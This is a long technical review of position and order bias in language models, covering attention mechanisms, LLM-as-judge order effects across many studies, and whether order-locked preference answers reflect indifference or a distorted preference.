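Causal attention can't fully explain order bias. In the decision-model audit, Laya and Von are both encoders built on ModernBERT-large, so their attention runs in both directions, with no causal mask. Laya still changed 28.8% of its answers in the table above, while Von changed none. The difference is that Von's attention treats the options identically wherever they appear, whereas Laya encodes each option's position.

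### Position encodings and attention sinks

Laya can distinguish the first option from the second because designers add a position encoding to the model. Without one, shuffling the tokens would leave the attention calculation unchanged, apart from what a causal mask reveals about order. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Most current models use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so that the distance between two tokens affects how strongly one attends to the other. The second option is closer to the answer than the first, and either kind of encoding lets the model learn to give weight to that closeness.

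*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measures how much each position in a ten-word passage contributes to the prediction of the next word, using two models with each type of encoding. The pattern was nearly identical for real and scrambled text, so it came from the models rather than the words. The weight on the most recent words grew with every layer, and in the last layer almost all of it fell on the final word. The opening words had some extra weight in the early layers, which faded in later ones.

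On its own, this would suggest that models favour the second option, but many judges favour the first. Predicting the next word of a story depends heavily on the word just before it, whereas a forced-choice prompt usually ends with an instruction such as "Reply with one letter only". A pull towards the end of the prompt therefore doesn't have to favour the second option.

Attention sinks can be misread in a similar way. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a great deal of attention whatever it means. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that in the smallest version of GPT-2, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first token 56% of their attention on average. Erasing the first token's identity made no difference, but giving it the second token's position encoding cut its share to under 2%. The sink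 therefore depends on position and hardly at all on content. Other models have sinks even though they lack parts of the circuit that produces this one, so the cause must vary between designs.

Attention sinks show how strongly a model can favour a position regardless of what is there, but they do not explain why the first of two options would benefit. The sink forms on the first token of a forced-choice prompt, which is a special marker or part of the instructions, not part of option A.

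Total attention is a poor guide to which candidate a model chooses. Lin and colleagues found that, with 80 candidates, Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list and Phi-4-mini gave more to the later candidates, yet both mostly chose early ones. If attention determines the choice, it must be the attention of particular heads, which an average over the whole model would hide.

### Heads that copy an option

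Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) found heads of this kind while studying persuasion in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. Models from four families answered four-option factual questions, once after a neutral sentence and once after a passage arguing for a wrong answer. The researchers kept the questions on which the passage switched the model from the correct answer to the one it argued for. Then, in the run with the misleading passage, they replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from the neutral run.

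Most replacements did nothing, but replacing a few heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call decision heads, restored much of the correct answer. In the Llama 3 model, the strongest was in layer 17. Its output fell into four tight clusters, one for each option, and successful persuasion moved the output directly from one cluster to another.

These heads appear to copy a decision and contribute very little to making it. Each option's tokens carry a code identifying the option before the head reads them, and the head passes on the code of whichever option it attends to. The researchers tested this by restoring only where the Llama head attended, leaving the information it copied unchanged. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 42.1 percentage points, nearly as much as the 47.3 points from restoring the head's entire output.

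Something close to a single number directs the head's attention. Each option's tokens score high or low along one direction in the vector space, and the option with the highest score gets the most attention. Artificially raising an option's score made the models choose it more often. In the persuasion experiments, heads in earlier layers picked up keywords from the misleading passage and changed these scores.

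Sun and colleagues tested only persuasion, so any link to position bias is an inference, though an attractive one. If the earlier layers also give the first option's tokens a slightly higher score because of their position, the content would outweigh this bonus when one option is clearly better. When the options are nearly equal, the bonus would determine which one the head attends to, and the head would then copy that option's code in full. This small bonus would change the answer completely, mainly on close calls, which is where JEV's flips occurred.

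Removing the rotary encoding at the decision heads left most of their attention pattern intact. If position does influence these heads, it has probably already shaped the options' vectors by the time the heads read them. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) is consistent with this. It found that when a model was given two contradictory passages, its internal state was closer to the first passage in every layer, so the lean was present before the model produced its answer.

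When a prompt letters its options A to D from top to bottom, the internal code for "option A" could represent the letter, the slot or both. Recording these heads during the key-swap control would show which.

### Switching off position bias in judges

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested pairwise judges directly by editing the activations of 41 judges with downloadable weights while they compared answers. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. On data not used to select the heads, disabling them reduced the bias by 51%.

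The same small part of the network accounts for much of the order effect across different kinds of question. Roughly half the bias or more remained, so other routes must also produce it or the remaining heads must partly compensate. The experiment also does not separate the effect of slot from that of label.

The researchers had to intervene on the model to find the right heads. A common shortcut estimates each component's importance from how much it seems to contribute to the output, but these estimates correlated only weakly (0.31) with the effect of removing the component. Published diagrams of "position heads" that rely on such estimates alone are therefore somewhat suspect.

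The timing is consistent with the persuasion study. In the median judge, editing the activations could reverse the verdict from 58% of the way through the layers, but the verdict became readable in the model's output vocabulary only at 91%. The middle layers therefore hold enough information to determine which answer wins well before the model is ready to output a letter. Correcting the letter probabilities at the end can still cancel the bias on average, but by then the model has largely made its decision.

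## Order effects when models judge answers

Two papers from 2023 made order effects in model judges widely known. In *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected answers to 80 questions from both ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, and asked a judge to score each pair of answers in one prompt. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% (66 of 80) when it came second. Someone could therefore make Vicuna look better than ChatGPT by always listing its answer second.

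GPT-4 was more consistent and favored the first answer instead. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second, and GPT-4's verdict changed with the order on 46% of the questions. When Vicuna was compared with the much weaker Alpaca-13B, the verdict changed on only about 5% of the questions.

The other paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used pairs that were as close as possible, with both answers coming from GPT-3.5:

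| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The ChatGPT judge in the first paper was also a version of GPT-3.5, but it tended to favor the answer in the second position. So even in 2023, the direction of the bias was not a fixed property of the model.

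The MT-Bench paper proposed showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, counting a win only if the same answer won both times, and calling every other result a tie. Many researchers adopted this rule. Shi and colleagues point out that the rule makes the verdicts usable but doesn't remove the bias. Both studies ran each order only once, so they couldn't separate the order effect from noise.

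### Fifteen judges on two benchmarks

Shi and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with those of a fixed baseline, Vicuna-13B, on 80 questions. On DevBench, a set of software design tasks, it compared the work of ten models with human work. The table gives position consistency and preference fairness, on which positive numbers mean a lean towards the second slot:

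| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 0.01 | 76% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 0.02 | 83% | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | −0.05 | 89% | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | −0.12 | 80% | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 0.18 | 23% | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 0.05 | 12% | 0.88 |

Llama 4 Scout, one of seven extra open models outside the main 15, is the most striking case. On MT-Bench it looked like a decent judge, about as consistent as Llama 3.3 70B. On DevBench it picked the second design in both orders on about 88% of pairs, and it gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the prompts. Testing it only on MT-Bench would not have revealed this bias.

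Tasks within a benchmark differed too. GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 when judging code and less consistent on other tasks.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges isn't random, because repeated prompts mostly gave the same verdict. That is right for most of the judges, but the published averages allow a finer check. Suppose a judge picks one answer with probability p. Three repeats then split two to one with probability 3p(1 − p), and each split lowers repetition stability by a third, so

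repetition stability = 1 − p(1 − p)

The repeat disagreement is therefore twice the shortfall in stability. Subtracting it from the flip rate gives the following for MT-Bench:

| Judge | Flip rate | Repeat disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 0% | 24 points |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 6% | 12 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
| o1-mini | 24% | 20% | 4 points |

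GPT-4o and o1-mini have the same consistency score for different reasons. Swapping the order of the answers causes almost all of GPT-4o's flips, while most of o1-mini's are noise that would occur without a swap. These numbers are rough because the repeats covered only 96 of the 2,400 pairs and the calculation ignores three-way splits, but the gap between the models is too large for rounding to explain.

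### Why close pairs flip

The strength of the order effect depends heavily on how much the two answers differ in quality. Shi and colleagues used regressions to find out what predicts a judge's consistency. On MT-Bench, leaving out the quality gap raised the unexplained variation by 25%, about as much as leaving out the identity of the judge. On DevBench the quality gap mattered just as much, but the judge's identity mattered far more. Leaving out answer length raised the unexplained variation by less than half a percent on either benchmark.

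Order should matter more when the two answers are closer in quality. Suppose, as a simple model, that coming first adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds of winning. If the answers are equally good, each wins 62% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, a difference of 24 percentage points. If one answer leads by 3 in log-odds, it wins 97% of the time when first and 92% when second, a difference of only 5 points. Near temperature zero, swapping the order changes the verdict only when the lead is smaller than 0.5.

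The evidence from Shi and colleagues is partly circular, however. They had no independent rating of quality, so they inferred it from the judges' own verdicts and counted an order-locked pair as half a win for each side. Say a model wins a share w of its pairs in both orders, loses a share l in both, and flips on the rest. Then

quality gap = |win rate − 1/2| = |w − l| / 2

The win rate's distance from 50% can never exceed half the consistency, which is w + l. A model with a 90% win rate must therefore have a consistency of at least 80%, whatever causes the flips. A model with a 50% win rate could still have perfect consistency, by winning half its pairs in both orders and losing the other half in both. Judges were less consistent on evenly matched models, but the arithmetic doesn't require this.

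Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, avoided the circularity by making the questions harder themselves. They gave five models 7,609 Italian reading questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Moving the right answer from first to second changed the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B by 1 point when the prompt included the passage and by 3 points when it didn't. The change was 18 points when both answers were irrelevant and the researchers arbitrarily treated one as right. The other models showed larger effects without the passage, though several often failed to give a valid answer to the harder versions.

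The same study covers two judging tasks. In one, the models chose the more useful of two answers from WebGPT, a question-answering system. In the other, they chose the more persuasive of two replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The accuracies in the two orders imply these first-slot rates:

| Model | WebGPT answers | ChangeMyView replies |
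|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 65% | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 64% | about 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 24% |
| Gemini 2 | 48% | 35% |

Every model leaned towards the second reply on the persuasion task, including four that leaned towards the first answer on the other task. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models have learned from online debates that the stronger argument tends to come later, as a rebuttal. That is plausible, but they left out the original post, so the models had to judge persuasiveness without seeing the opinion the replies were meant to change.

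### Judges in 2026

In *PERSO*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) used the same forum but got a very different result. They included the original post and asked models to score each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 4, without ties, rather than pick a winner. Of 15 model set-ups, 12 picked the first reply 45% to 58% of the time. Gemma 27B and two DeepSeek models picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time.

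Gemma 3 12B appears in both studies and was among the 12 fairly balanced set-ups here, so the use of newer models can't fully explain the difference. The post, the scoring format or the choice of replies must have mattered, but the studies don't show which. PERSO has only 200 pairs, so the standard error is about 3.5 points and most of the 12 are hard to distinguish from an even split. Since each pair appeared in only one order, a judge with opposite biases on different pairs would also look balanced.

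By contrast, the figures from Yagubyan given earlier, 72% for GPT-4o-mini and 59% for GPT-4.1-mini, seem to show a lean towards the first answer. But the sample is small, and the meaning of "first" is also a problem, because response A came from GPT-4o-mini and response B from GPT-4o. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have preferred its own answers.

GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on more than a quarter of the questions, even though the order of the answers was randomised. If "A" meant the first slot, the judge would have picked the first slot 50 times in a row on some questions and the second slot 50 times in a row on another. "A" much more likely refers to the answer itself. If so, the 72% measures whose answers the judge preferred and is weak evidence about position bias.

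*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) provides better evidence on recent judges. The two versions in each pair contain the same answer to a user's question and an ad for the same product, and differ mainly in where the ad appears. Eight judges answered six questions about each pair. They could call a tie and were told not to write out a step-by-step analysis. The swap error, the share of verdicts that were inconsistent when the two versions swapped places, averaged 31.4%. It was lowest for Grok 4.1, at 24.4%, and highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 44.1%.

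Swap error depended as much on the question as on the judge. With the advertisement marked as sponsored, GPT-5.4 had a swap error of 12.7% when asked which version read more naturally, and 51.6% on the same pairs when asked which advertisement it would be more likely to click. A language model doesn't click on advertisements, so it may have had little to base the second answer on.

Ties can make a judge look more consistent than it is, since a judge that always called a tie would have a swap error of zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest swap error, 12.3%, on a question about helpfulness that it answered with a tie 91% of the time.

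On overall preference, six of the eight judges leaned towards the second version. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the first in 35% to 37% of its untied verdicts and Claude Opus 4.6 in about 41%, while Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards the first. GPT-5.4 had no clear lean, at 49%, but its swap error on this question was still 13% to 23%, so its flips must have gone in both directions and roughly cancelled out. Ai and colleagues estimated these leans with an order term in a Bradley–Terry model, a method covered later along with the 21-judge study *DIAL*.

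### Finding a planted flaw

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test. They took experiments from published machine-learning papers and had a language model write each one up as a proposal of about 1,050 words. The model then made a copy with one methodological flaw, such as tuning one method more than the method it is compared with. The median edit changed 2% of the text. Judges saw both designs, once in each order, and had to name the sounder one.

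On the 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders 77.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. Both models were right 86% to 88% of the time when each order was counted separately, so Opus 5 changed its choice when the order changed on roughly 16% to 20% of pairs.

Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse. It was right about 66% of the time in a single order, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. It flipped on 871 pairs (47%) and was wrong in both orders on only about 10%, so most of the pairs it failed were ones it got right in one order. The flip rate rose from 33% with Opus 4.5 to 47% with Opus 4.6, then fell to 23% with Opus 4.7.

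When a judge's choice flipped with the order, the judge had usually picked the first slot both times, so it was right only when the sound design came first. Ebadian and colleagues asked only once in each order, so some flips are surely noise, but noise alone would favor each slot about equally often.

They have no firm explanation for the lean, but they guess that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model judges the sound one. A plain preference for the first slot would produce the same pattern. Pairs of equally sound designs could help separate the two explanations, because a plain preference would still favour the first slot without a flawed design.

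A judge that favours the first design will sometimes pick the sound one without noticing the flaw in the other. To see how often this happened, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 read the judges' reasoning in 8,781 cases where a judge was right in exactly one order. In 85.5% of them, the reasoning identified the planted flaw and why it mattered. In another 14.4%, it pointed to the right part of the design but gave a different reason. In the remaining eight cases, it identified no flaw. For Opus 4.6, the reasoning fully identified the flaw in 92% of cases.

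This is good evidence that the judges read the designs and found the relevant difference, but weaker evidence that the difference decided the verdict. The flaw is nearly the only thing that separates the two designs, so a judge that favoured whichever came first and justified the choice afterwards would probably discuss the flaw anyway. The check also covers only the order in which the judge was right. In one example from the paper, a judge called the exclusion of certain failures a red flag when the sound design came first, but defended it when the sound design came second.

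The order also left traces on pairs that no flip rate would pick up. Looking only at pairs that a judge got right in both orders, Ebadian and colleagues compared its stated confidence and the length of its reasoning. When the sound design came second, several models were less confident and reasoned for longer. The pattern was strongest in the Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. (Gemini reported high confidence on every pair, so its confidence carried no information.)

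Longer thinking alone doesn't explain why models are less confident when the sound design comes second. If it did, reasoning length should barely change between orders on pairs where confidence stayed the same. But even on those pairs, Opus 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 reasoned for significantly longer when the sound design came second.

The flip rates in this study are higher than they would be on an ordinary sample of pairs, because the researchers removed pairs that a panel of models had solved in both orders. Suppose a judge flips on 400 of 4,000 pairs, a rate of 10%. If the researchers drop 2,000 easy pairs on which it never flipped, the same judge's rate doubles to 20%. Some of the remaining pairs may also have no right answer. The researchers estimate that 86% of the planted flaws make the design worse, based on a review by people with graduate training in machine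 learning. They also built most of the pairs with Opus 4.6, which could have raised or lowered that model's own score.

Scoring each design alone, on a scale from 0 to 100, removes the order effect, but it also prevents the model from comparing the designs directly. Every model was less accurate this way, by 4 to 19 points, and Opus 5 fell to 68.8%. Opus 4.6's accuracy dropped the least, probably because the order effect had already lowered it so much in the paired version.

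### The same judges in two studies

Four judges appear in both *LLMAdBench* and *Tampered ML*, which makes it possible to see how far a flip rate carries over from one task to another. The *LLMAdBench* figures are for overall preference, averaged over marked and unmarked advertisements:

| Judge | Flip rate, Tampered ML | Swap error, LLMAdBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24% | 42% |
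| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 30% |

Order effects hardly carry over from one task to another. Opus 4.6 was by far the least steady of the four models at finding flaws, but steadier than Gemini and DeepSeek at comparing advertisements. The usual direction of the bias also changed, from the first slot in *Tampered ML* to the second in *LLMAdBench*.

Some of this difference probably comes from the tasks themselves, and some comes from how the researchers measured it. The judges in *Tampered ML* could reason at length, while those in *LLMAdBench* had to answer at once. *LLMAdBench* also allowed ties, so a change from "A" to "tie" counts as an error there and has no equivalent in a forced choice. A judge that picked at random would also flip more often with three equally likely answers (67% of pairs) than with two (50%).

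The choice of pairs makes comparisons across years just as unreliable. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs in the 2023 MT-Bench test and on 82% in the MT-Bench test by Shi and colleagues. The increase may not reflect a better judge, because the first test used two answers from the same model and the second used answers from 30 models of widely varying quality. *LLMAdBench* and *Tampered ML* also don't report how often a judge changes its verdict when the identical prompt is repeated, so an unknown part of every figure in the table above is noise.

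## Order effects when models state preferences: indifference or distortion

When a model's stated preference changes with the order of the options, the model may be indifferent between them, or it may have a real preference that the order sometimes keeps it from stating. The order effect does little harm if the model is indifferent, but if it has a real preference, a researcher can record the opposite of what it favours.

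### How often the order decides

For the study described earlier of what a future update should improve, Yazan adapted 32 qualities, such as honesty, pride and clarity about one's own preferences, from questionnaires that psychologists use to study how people see themselves. The four models answered with reasoning switched off, after a system message that told them there was no right answer. The order effects differed widely:

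| Model | Decisive pairs whose winner flips | Position-bias score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.8% | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.8% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.8% | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.2% | 0.45 |

The position-bias score is 0 if the slot makes no difference and 1 if the model always picks the same slot. It presumably measures the gap between the two slots' shares of answers. If so, about 99% of Claude Sonnet 5's flips favoured the same slot, as did about 91% of Qwen's. Random answering, which the flip rates alone could not rule out, would have split the flips roughly evenly between the slots, so these two models were not simply answering at random. For GPT-5.6-Terra the figure is only about 69%, so more than half of its flips could be noise or opposite biases that cancel out.

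Nothing in that study depended on the answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, raised the stakes by having each model start on whichever task it picked. They gave 20 models 900 pairs of questions, most of them from the website Quora, and 720 pairs of work tasks from GDPval, a collection of assignments from 44 occupations. Each pair appeared in a random order, with the letter A always on the first option. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for the first slot. The table converts some of their estimates into the chance that a model picks the first option when it likes both equally:

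| Model | Questions | Work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

Having to do the work didn't remove the bias. Its direction depended on the material: 14 of the 20 models favoured the second option on the questions, and 15 favoured the first on the work tasks, although some of these biases are too small to distinguish from zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that longer task descriptions strengthen the effect. That might explain why the bias was larger on the work tasks, but not why Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias changed direction.

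These percentages apply to evenly matched pairs, and a strong preference can outweigh the bias. On the questions, the gap between a model's favourite and least favourite category was typically larger than the largest slot bias of any model, so order mattered mainly for options closer together in the ranking. Anthropic also reports task preferences in the system cards for new Claude models, and anyone using such choices to assess a model's welfare has to account for biases of this size.

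Order can also make preferences look incoherent. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and a researcher shows it each pair from X, Y and Z once, with the two options in random order. Two of the eight equally likely sets of answers are cycles, so the model will produce a cycle 25% of the time, the same rate as a model that chooses at random.

Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, and checked how much of this came from position bias. On the questions, the correlation between capability and cycling weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60 when they left out the six most biased models. On the work tasks, leaving out seven such models gave a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues still prefer the unfiltered results, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will act, but less so for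 drawing conclusions about its values, since a model that liked X, Y and Z equally and always chose whichever came first would produce cycles without having conflicting preferences.

### The case for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue in an appendix that most order effects are of this harmless kind. A model that must answer A or B can't say that it has no preference, so it may default to one letter instead. They call this a learned strategy and offer several observations as support. On pairs where the models had no firm choice, each model tended to favor the same letter, A for GPT-4o and B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Order effects were rarer in larger models. In the earlier example of the money and the car, GPT-4o stuck to A only at the middle sum, 3,000 dollars. For a wide range of models, averaging the two orders gave utilities that predicted held-out choices better.

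The appendix was a response to public criticism. A thread on X had shown cases where the order of the options influenced the answer more than their content did. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic accepted that the researchers had controlled for order by averaging, but thought the thread suggested that the preferences were weak at best and that unrelated habits might outweigh them. A defender replied that order was just another source of variance, which the paper's statistical model already allowed for, and that this variance shrank in larger models. Mazeika also replied, saying the new appendix showed that order effects were a way for some models to represent indifference.

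The defender is right that the paper's statistical model can accommodate order-locked pairs. This Thurstonian model gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single value. If two curves overlap heavily, the model predicts something close to an even split. Averaging the two orders also turns an order-locked pair into an even split, so the model can fit it with wider curves.

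This doesn't answer the critic, because an even split can come from indifference, random answers, or a position bias that overrides a real preference, and the fitted variance is the same in each case. The critic's worry about weak preferences also goes further than the thread supports, since a model can have strong preferences on most pairs and still choose by position when the options are close.

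Pairs of identical options give better evidence that indifference produces locking. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation. In 170 of the pairs, the two portfolios were identical. The models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first.

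Buchanan and Foster score the answers from 0, when one option gets all the probability, to 1, when both options are equally likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000. GPT-4o scored 0.009, giving one option about 99.5% of the probability. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, scoring 0.836, or roughly 58 to 42. Replacing A and B with randomly chosen tokens made no meaningful difference, which suggests that the models favored an option for its position rather than its letter.

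When choosing between identical portfolios, where they can't have a preference, many models pick the same slot almost every time. The indifference reading depends on this, but it also depends on the converse, that a model which picks this way has no preference, which tests with identical portfolios can't show.

### What a locked pair leaves open

The slot-bonus model used earlier for judges also applies here. Let g be the utility of the money minus the utility of the car, and let b be the bonus for coming first. At temperature zero, the language model picks the money if g + b > 0 when the money comes first, and if g − b > 0 when the car comes first, so the pair locks whenever g lies between −b and b. A locked answer therefore shows that the utility gap is smaller than the bonus, but the gap may not be zero, and it could be large if the bonus is large.

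GPT-4o's answers about the car fit a model with a definite preference. Imagine a model that values money by its natural logarithm, thinks the car is worth 4,500 dollars and gives the first option a bonus of 0.5:

| Sum | Gap (money minus car) | Money first | Car first | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | −1.50 | −1.00, picks the car | −2.00, picks the car | B, A |
| 3,000 dollars | −0.41 | 0.09, picks the money | −0.91, picks the car | A, A |
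| 10,000 dollars | 0.80 | 1.30, picks the money | 0.30, picks the money | A, B |

This imaginary model gives the same six answers as GPT-4o, but it prefers the car to 3,000 dollars and takes the money only because it comes first. A model with the same bonus that valued the car at exactly 3,000 dollars would also give these six answers.

Asking about more sums would distinguish these two models. The one that values the car at 4,500 dollars locks for sums between about 2,700 and 7,400 dollars, and the one that values it at 3,000 dollars locks between about 1,800 and 4,900, so only the first would lock at 6,000. If the bonus is constant, the model is truly indifferent at the middle of its locked range on a logarithmic scale.

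The better fit from averaging the two orders also doesn't show whether the model is indifferent or has a weak preference that the order overrides, because the fit should improve in both cases. Utilities can't predict the winner of a locked pair from a single order, since the result depends on the order and not on the options. Averaging turns the pair into a tie, which is right if the model is indifferent and roughly right if its preference is weak.

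High overall accuracy does not rule out distortion either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted the same kind of utility model to seven recent language models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. But if a model locked on a tenth of its pairs, and the utilities predicted half of those answers and all of the others, the accuracy would be 95% whether or not the model had preferences on the locked pairs.

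Zhou and Ackerman also raise a doubt that affects both readings. A model's rankings may be consistent without having much influence on what it does elsewhere. As a reward for good writing, they offered each model either an outcome it had ranked highly or one it had ranked low. Blind judges preferred the version written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

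Letting the model say it has no preference would test the stand-in idea more directly. If locking is only a way around the forced choice, most of it should disappear once ties are allowed. In judging tasks, the Phi-4 judge and the eight judges in *LLMAdBench* could all call ties, yet their verdicts still often conflicted between orders. This counts somewhat against the idea but doesn't refute it for preferences, because some of those conflicts are noise and a judge may treat a tie as a failure to do its job.

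*Mind the Gap* (2026) has a suitable prompt for testing whether models choose by position because they are indifferent. It gives the model a moral dilemma with two possible actions and also allows the answers "Equal" and "Depends". A researcher could take pairs where the model picks the same slot in both orders when forced to choose, then ask them again in both orders with these extra answers. If the model is indifferent, it should now mostly answer "Equal". If it keeps picking the same slot, that would be evidence against indifference as the explanation.

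### The case for distortion

Yin and colleagues look for hidden preferences by raising the temperature. They ask about each pair equally often in both orders, and sort the pairs into three kinds:

- A preference is robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature zero, and also wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- A preference is fragile if the pair locks at temperature zero, but one option wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
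- The model is indifferent if the pair locks at temperature zero and each option wins half the time at temperature 1.

Their worked example has an option a with a utility of 5 and an option b with a utility of 5.1. Coming first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, whichever option comes first wins (5.2 against 5.1 for a, 5.3 against 5 for b), so the answers don't show that b is preferred. To imitate temperature 1, they add a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option. When it comes first, a then wins 62.5% of the time and b wins 87.5% of the time. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

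Yin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, asking each model to choose the better of two colours for a child's room. Each model was given one pair at each of four quality levels, making 12 pairs in all. All 12 locked at temperature zero. At temperature 1, with 600 answers per pair, eight showed a statistically significant preference. In five of these, the preferred colour was chosen only 54% to 56% of the time, and three of the five would no longer be significant after a strict correction for running 12 tests. In the other three, it was chosen 61% to 65% of the time, which chance can't plausibly explain. A similar test on résumés found significant preferences in five of 12 pairs, none of them among Claude 3 Haiku's pairs.

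Llama's choice between burgundy and hot pink is an example of distortion. Hot pink won 65% of the answers overall, and whichever colour came second won 84%. These figures imply that Llama chose hot pink about 99% of the time when it came second, but only about 31% of the time when it came first. The 84% comes from a sample of 100, so this split is rough. At temperature zero, Llama would therefore pick burgundy whenever hot pink came first, even though it favours hot pink overall.

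Llama's preference for hot pink is probably stronger than the 65% average suggests. When hot pink comes second, its share is close to 100% and can't rise much further, which holds the average down. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders avoids this ceiling and suggests that Llama would choose hot pink between 75% and 90% of the time if order had no effect. So at least some of the preferences that Yin and colleagues describe as small may not be small.

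The ceiling can also hide a preference completely. If a model picks the second candidate every time, even at temperature 1, each résumé wins half the time regardless of what the model prefers. Claude 3 Haiku nearly did this when comparing weak résumés, as did GPT-4o-mini when comparing either the weakest or the best, so the even splits in those cases are not evidence of indifference.

Indifference is also hard to establish in principle. With 600 answers, a researcher can just about distinguish a share of 54% from an even split, and with 60,000, a share of 50.5%. Given enough samples, most "indifferent" pairs would probably turn out to be slightly fragile. It is more useful to measure how strong a preference the order can override, and the burgundy pair suggests that it can override a considerable one.

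The study can't show how often this happens, because Yin and colleagues chose only pairs in which neither option won consistently. The locking at temperature zero was therefore largely a result of how they chose the pairs. The test for hidden preferences also covers only three small, older models.

### Good options first, poor options second

The direction of the bias in this study depended on the quality of the options. The table gives the first-slot rate at temperature 1, including a follow-up with the larger Claude Sonnet 4:

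| Model and task | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

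Every model favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but the models switched at different quality levels. If the four levels were pooled, GPT-4o-mini would appear to choose the first option 60% of the time on colours, which would hide two much stronger biases in opposite directions.

A constant bonus for the first slot can't produce this pattern, so the simple model above is at best an approximation for options of similar quality. The pattern is also hard to explain with the stand-in idea, because a model that used one fixed answer to mean "no preference" should give that answer for poor options as well as good ones.

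However, Mazeika and colleagues asked for a letter, while Yin and colleagues asked for the name of the colour or candidate, so models in the second study could not express indifference by always answering "A". Repeating the colour pairs with lettered options would show whether the models then always choose the same letter.

Yin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model compares each option with a standard it picked up in training, so that options above the standard look better than they are and options below it look worse. They admit that this doesn't explain their results with three options, where some models favoured the middle one. More simply, a model may tend to accept the first option if it is good enough and otherwise move on to the next, but the study doesn't test this either.

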